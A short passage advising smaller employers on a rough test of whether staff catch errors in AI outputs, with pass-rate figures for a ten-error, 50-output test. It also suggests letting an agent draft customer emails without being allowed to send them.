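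A smaller employer can use a rougher test where mistakes do less harm. Suppose the test contains ten errors among 50 outputs, and passing requires catching at least 8. Someone who catches 90 per cent of errors would pass about 93 per cent of the time, and someone who catches 40 per cent would pass about 1 per cent of the time. Someone who catches 70 per cent would still pass about 38 per cent of the time, and the high error rate would make everyone more alert than usual, but the test would at least identify people who hardly check at all. An employer that cannot afford even this test could limit what the system does without approval, for example by letting the agent draft emails to customers but not send them.
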